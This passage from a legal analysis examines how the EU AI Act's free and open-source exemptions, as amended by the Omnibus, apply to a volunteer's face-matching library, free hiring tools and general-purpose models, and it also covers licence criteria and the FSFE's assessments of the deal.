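The exemption also shrinks whenever lawmakers add a prohibition to Article 5. The Omnibus added one that bars providers from marketing an image generator that foreseeably produces intimate images of real people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards. The test is what users can get from the system "without requiring significant technical modification". A developer who trains her model to refuse such requests is probably safe if someone later retrains it to comply. She may not be safe if her only safeguard is a filter that users can switch off by deleting one line of code.

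### The volunteer's library

Whether the volunteer's face-matching library is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines by what the provider writes in the instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. If she describes a general tool for comparing two photographs, she is probably not offering a high-risk system. If she advertises it for finding wanted people in a crowd, she may be, and the free licence would not exempt her. Even so, she would be a provider only if she placed the system on the market or put it into service.

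A company that builds the volunteer's library into its border product is the provider of a high-risk system. Like Parliament's text, Article 25(4) requires the company to make a written agreement with its suppliers. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* exempts suppliers who make "tools, services, processes, or components" publicly available under a free and open-source licence, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Parliament had left this protection in a recital, but it is now in a binding article, so the volunteer can refuse to sign.

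The 2024 wording reproduced by activeMind.legal did not include "AI model" in the list of things whose suppliers need an agreement. The Omnibus added it to that list but not to the list of exempt items, which could cause confusion. A narrow free model is probably still exempt, because recital 103 counts models as components.

Under recital 103 of the adopted Act, a component loses the exemptions if its developer charges for it or otherwise makes money from it. The recital's examples, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103*, include paid technical support. The examples in Parliament's recital were nearly the same, but under Parliament's text a developer with such income lost the exemption only if the component was also part of a regulated system.

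If the volunteer sells support to a few users, the company could therefore demand a written agreement from her. She could reply that Article 25(4) contains no condition about money and that a recital cannot add one. A monthly donation is less of a problem because the recital does not list donations. Publishing the library in an open repository does not by itself count as making money from it. Under Parliament's recital, it would not have counted as placing the library on the market either, which would have been more useful to her.

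Under Article 25, anyone who turns an ordinary AI system already on the market into a high-risk one becomes its provider, but the original provider must help. Since the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Article 2(12) probably exempts the volunteer from this duty if her library counts as a complete system, but the paragraph on cooperation has no exception of its own for free licences.

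She can end the duty to cooperate, and so avoid the argument, by clearly specifying that her system is not to be changed into a high-risk system. She should write this in the documentation as a statement of the library's purpose. If she made it a licence condition, the FSFE would regard the library as proprietary, and she might also lose the Act's exemptions.

### A free hiring tool

If a firm releases applicant-ranking software under a free licence and makes its money by hosting it for employers, the system is still high-risk, so the exemption does not apply. From December 2027, the firm must meet the same requirements as a proprietary competitor.

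A small open-source company may get some relief under the Omnibus, though no more than a proprietary company of the same size. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and all of them can set up quality management in a simpler way that was previously open only to micro-enterprises.

The result is odder if a group of students publishes the same program in a repository and does no business. They have probably not placed it on the market, because that requires commercial activity, and they have not supplied it directly to an employer. An employer who downloads and uses the program is a deployer, but it is not clear that anyone is the provider, so perhaps nobody has to carry out the conformity assessment.

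Article 25 does not obviously close this gap. It makes people providers when they rename, substantially modify or repurpose a system, but only if someone has already placed that system on the market or put it into service. A regulator could argue that the employer puts the program into service by supplying it for its own use. But an employer who only downloaded the program would still not meet the definition of a provider, which also requires that the employer developed the program or had it developed.

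### General-purpose models

The exemption helps developers of general-purpose models more, because they all have duties even when nobody uses their models for anything risky. The European Commission's *Article 53* waives two of the four basic duties for free models: drawing up technical documentation and providing information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use.

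Osborne also lists Article 54(6), which exempts developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. None of these exemptions applies if the model poses systemic risk.

| Duty | Proprietary model, no systemic risk | Free model, no systemic risk | Free model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
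| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set two criteria for a general-purpose model, according to the summary in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The developer must have used more than 10^23 floating-point operations to train the model, and the model must be able to generate language, or generate images or video from text.

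A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A university that trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^21 operations. This is well below the threshold, so the university would normally have none of these duties.

Suppose a research company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and releases the weights under a free licence. Training takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which makes the model general-purpose but keeps it below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The company does not have to write either set of documentation. It must still have a copyright policy that covers finding and respecting notices from rights holders who do not want their works mined, and it must summarise its training content on the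 AI Office's template.

If the company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data, it uses about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The company then has every duty in the table, even if it publishes the same things as before. Under *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse such a model. This is defensible, because users can remove the safeguards from published weights and the company cannot take the weights back. But some of the duties fit a published model badly. For example, protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until the company releases them.

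The copyright duties still apply to free models because publishing a model's weights does not reveal what data the developer used. The exemption does not require developers to publish their training data or training code. If the town's housing model were a free general-purpose model, its critic would get the weights but only a summary of the data.

Companies that build on free models may also find the exemption inconvenient. Suppose a supplier builds an employer a hiring tool on the 70-billion-parameter model. Article 53(2) excuses the research company from giving the supplier documentation. But the hiring tool is high-risk, so Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the supplier and whoever provides the AI model. Its exception for free components does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act would make the research company negotiate with the supplier over information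 that Article 53(2) excuses it from preparing. It is hard to see how this would work if thousands of companies had downloaded the model.

### Which licences qualify

Article 3 does not define a free and open-source licence. According to *Recital 102 Transparency obligations for general-purpose AI models under open-source license* on ai-act-law.eu, such a licence must let users "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the work or modified versions of it. It may require them to credit the original provider and to pass the work on under identical or similar terms, according to Legal AIR's *Is Open Source AI exempt from transparency requirements?*. This description covers the usual Free Software licences, including "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to grant the same freedoms.

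Many developers call their models open but add restrictions. In slides for the 2024 FOSDEM conference, the FSFE project manager Singhal (2024) gives Meta's language model Llama 2 as an example. Its licence forbids certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences with such user thresholds and licences that allow only research or non-commercial use.

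It is unclear whether a licence that bans one dangerous use would qualify for the exemption. Recital 102 suggests that it would not, because the only conditions it mentions are crediting the original provider and keeping the same or comparable distribution terms. But the recital is not binding, and Article 53(2) requires the licence to allow "usage" without adding "for any purpose". A regulator might therefore accept a narrow ban, although the FSFE would not.

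The FSFE set out its objections in its 2024 paper on AI licensing, *Free Software and AI openness*. It argues that restricting how people may use AI reduces their control over technology and makes AI harder to inspect, and warns that a growing number of special licences will be incompatible with one another. For example, a copyleft licence may forbid developers to add restrictions when they pass on a combined program, while an AI licence may require them to include its list of forbidden uses. A developer who passes on a program containing code under both licences cannot comply with both. The FSFE recommends preserving the four freedoms, keeping AI licences compatible with Free Software licences, and involving civil society in efforts to make AI more open.

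There is a reasonable case for use restrictions. A developer may foresee a harm that no law yet prohibits, or that the law in some countries does little to prevent. She may also feel responsible for what people do with her work, and a licence is one of the few tools she has. Singhal answers that ethical checks belong in regulation, not in software licences.

Where regulation exists, it is stronger than a licence restriction. The Act's ban on social scoring binds everyone, and authorities enforce it, whereas a volunteer developer would have to find and sue anyone who broke her licence. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not stop an army from putting her face-matching library in a weapon. A free licence could not forbid that use either, and an army might ignore a licence that forbade it.

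### The FSFE's verdict

Sander assessed the deal in an FSFE podcast (*Transcript of SFP#24*) in February 2024, after the negotiators had reached it but before Parliament's final vote. He said that "we can all be quite happy what we achieved in total", but also called the result "far from perfect". He thought it was not yet clear how the rules would work in practice, and he wanted to watch the Commission's guidelines and later decisions closely. He also hoped that the movement could reuse the new wording in future debates.

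It is hard to tell how happy he was with the AI Act in particular, because he was discussing it together with the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive. For instance, his statement that the Commission had already proposed an exemption, though not a good one, was true only of the other two laws.

The FSFE was more positive that September in its annual report, *Software Freedom in Europe 2024* (2024). It wrote that lawmakers had "largely complied with our demands" by putting an exemption for Free Software in the articles themselves. By its account, both the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive now contained the position the FSFE had presented at the hearing in Parliament.

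This describes the border example fairly well, since the company has the high-risk duties and the volunteer does not have to help it. It describes the rest of the Act less well. The firm with the free hiring tool gets no exemption, and developers of general-purpose models keep some duties however little they earn. Recital 103 also makes the exemption for components depend on how developers earn money, a condition the FSFE had opposed in 2023. The annual report mentions none of these limits.

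In July 2025, the FSFE defended the Act against companies that wanted to postpone it by at least two years. Their chief executives had sent the Commission an open letter. About 50 civil society organisations, including EDRi and consumer groups, responded with a letter asking the Commission to keep to the timetable. In the FSFE podcast episode *SFP#36*, Sander supported the civil society letter. He said that a pause would leave AI unregulated and consumers unprotected, and he asked listeners to tell politicians not to delay the Act further.

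The companies also argued that regulation would weaken Europe's digital sovereignty. Sander called this argument misleading. For the FSFE, sovereignty means control over technology, which requires Free Software, and Sander did not see how unregulated AI from Europe would provide that control.

The host of the episode read out most of Article 2(12), including the exception for high-risk systems, and asked Sander if he wanted to add anything. Sander restated the FSFE's aim of protecting small projects when large technology companies use their work. He did not discuss the exceptions or Article 53(2), although the duties for general-purpose models were about to take effect and the companies had lobbied mainly about them. Lawmakers later postponed the high-risk rules, but not those duties.

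The FSFE does not appear to have published a clause-by-clause assessment of the adopted exemption. No title that the FSFE tagged "AI" up to September 2025 suggests one. The summaries on the FSFE's *News* (2026) page from November 2025 to early December 2026 deal with the Cyber Resilience Act, Apple's and Google's control over phones, and public procurement. They do not mention the AI Act or the Omnibus.

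The FSFE has returned to a position on procurement close to its demands of 2022. In June 2026, the Commission presented a strategy for technological sovereignty. According to the FSFE's press release *EU Tech Sovereignty*, the planned Cloud and AI Development Act would give Free Software priority when public bodies buy cloud and AI software, and would require them to make software bought with public money available for reuse. The FSFE welcomed this but warned that public bodies might exploit loopholes.
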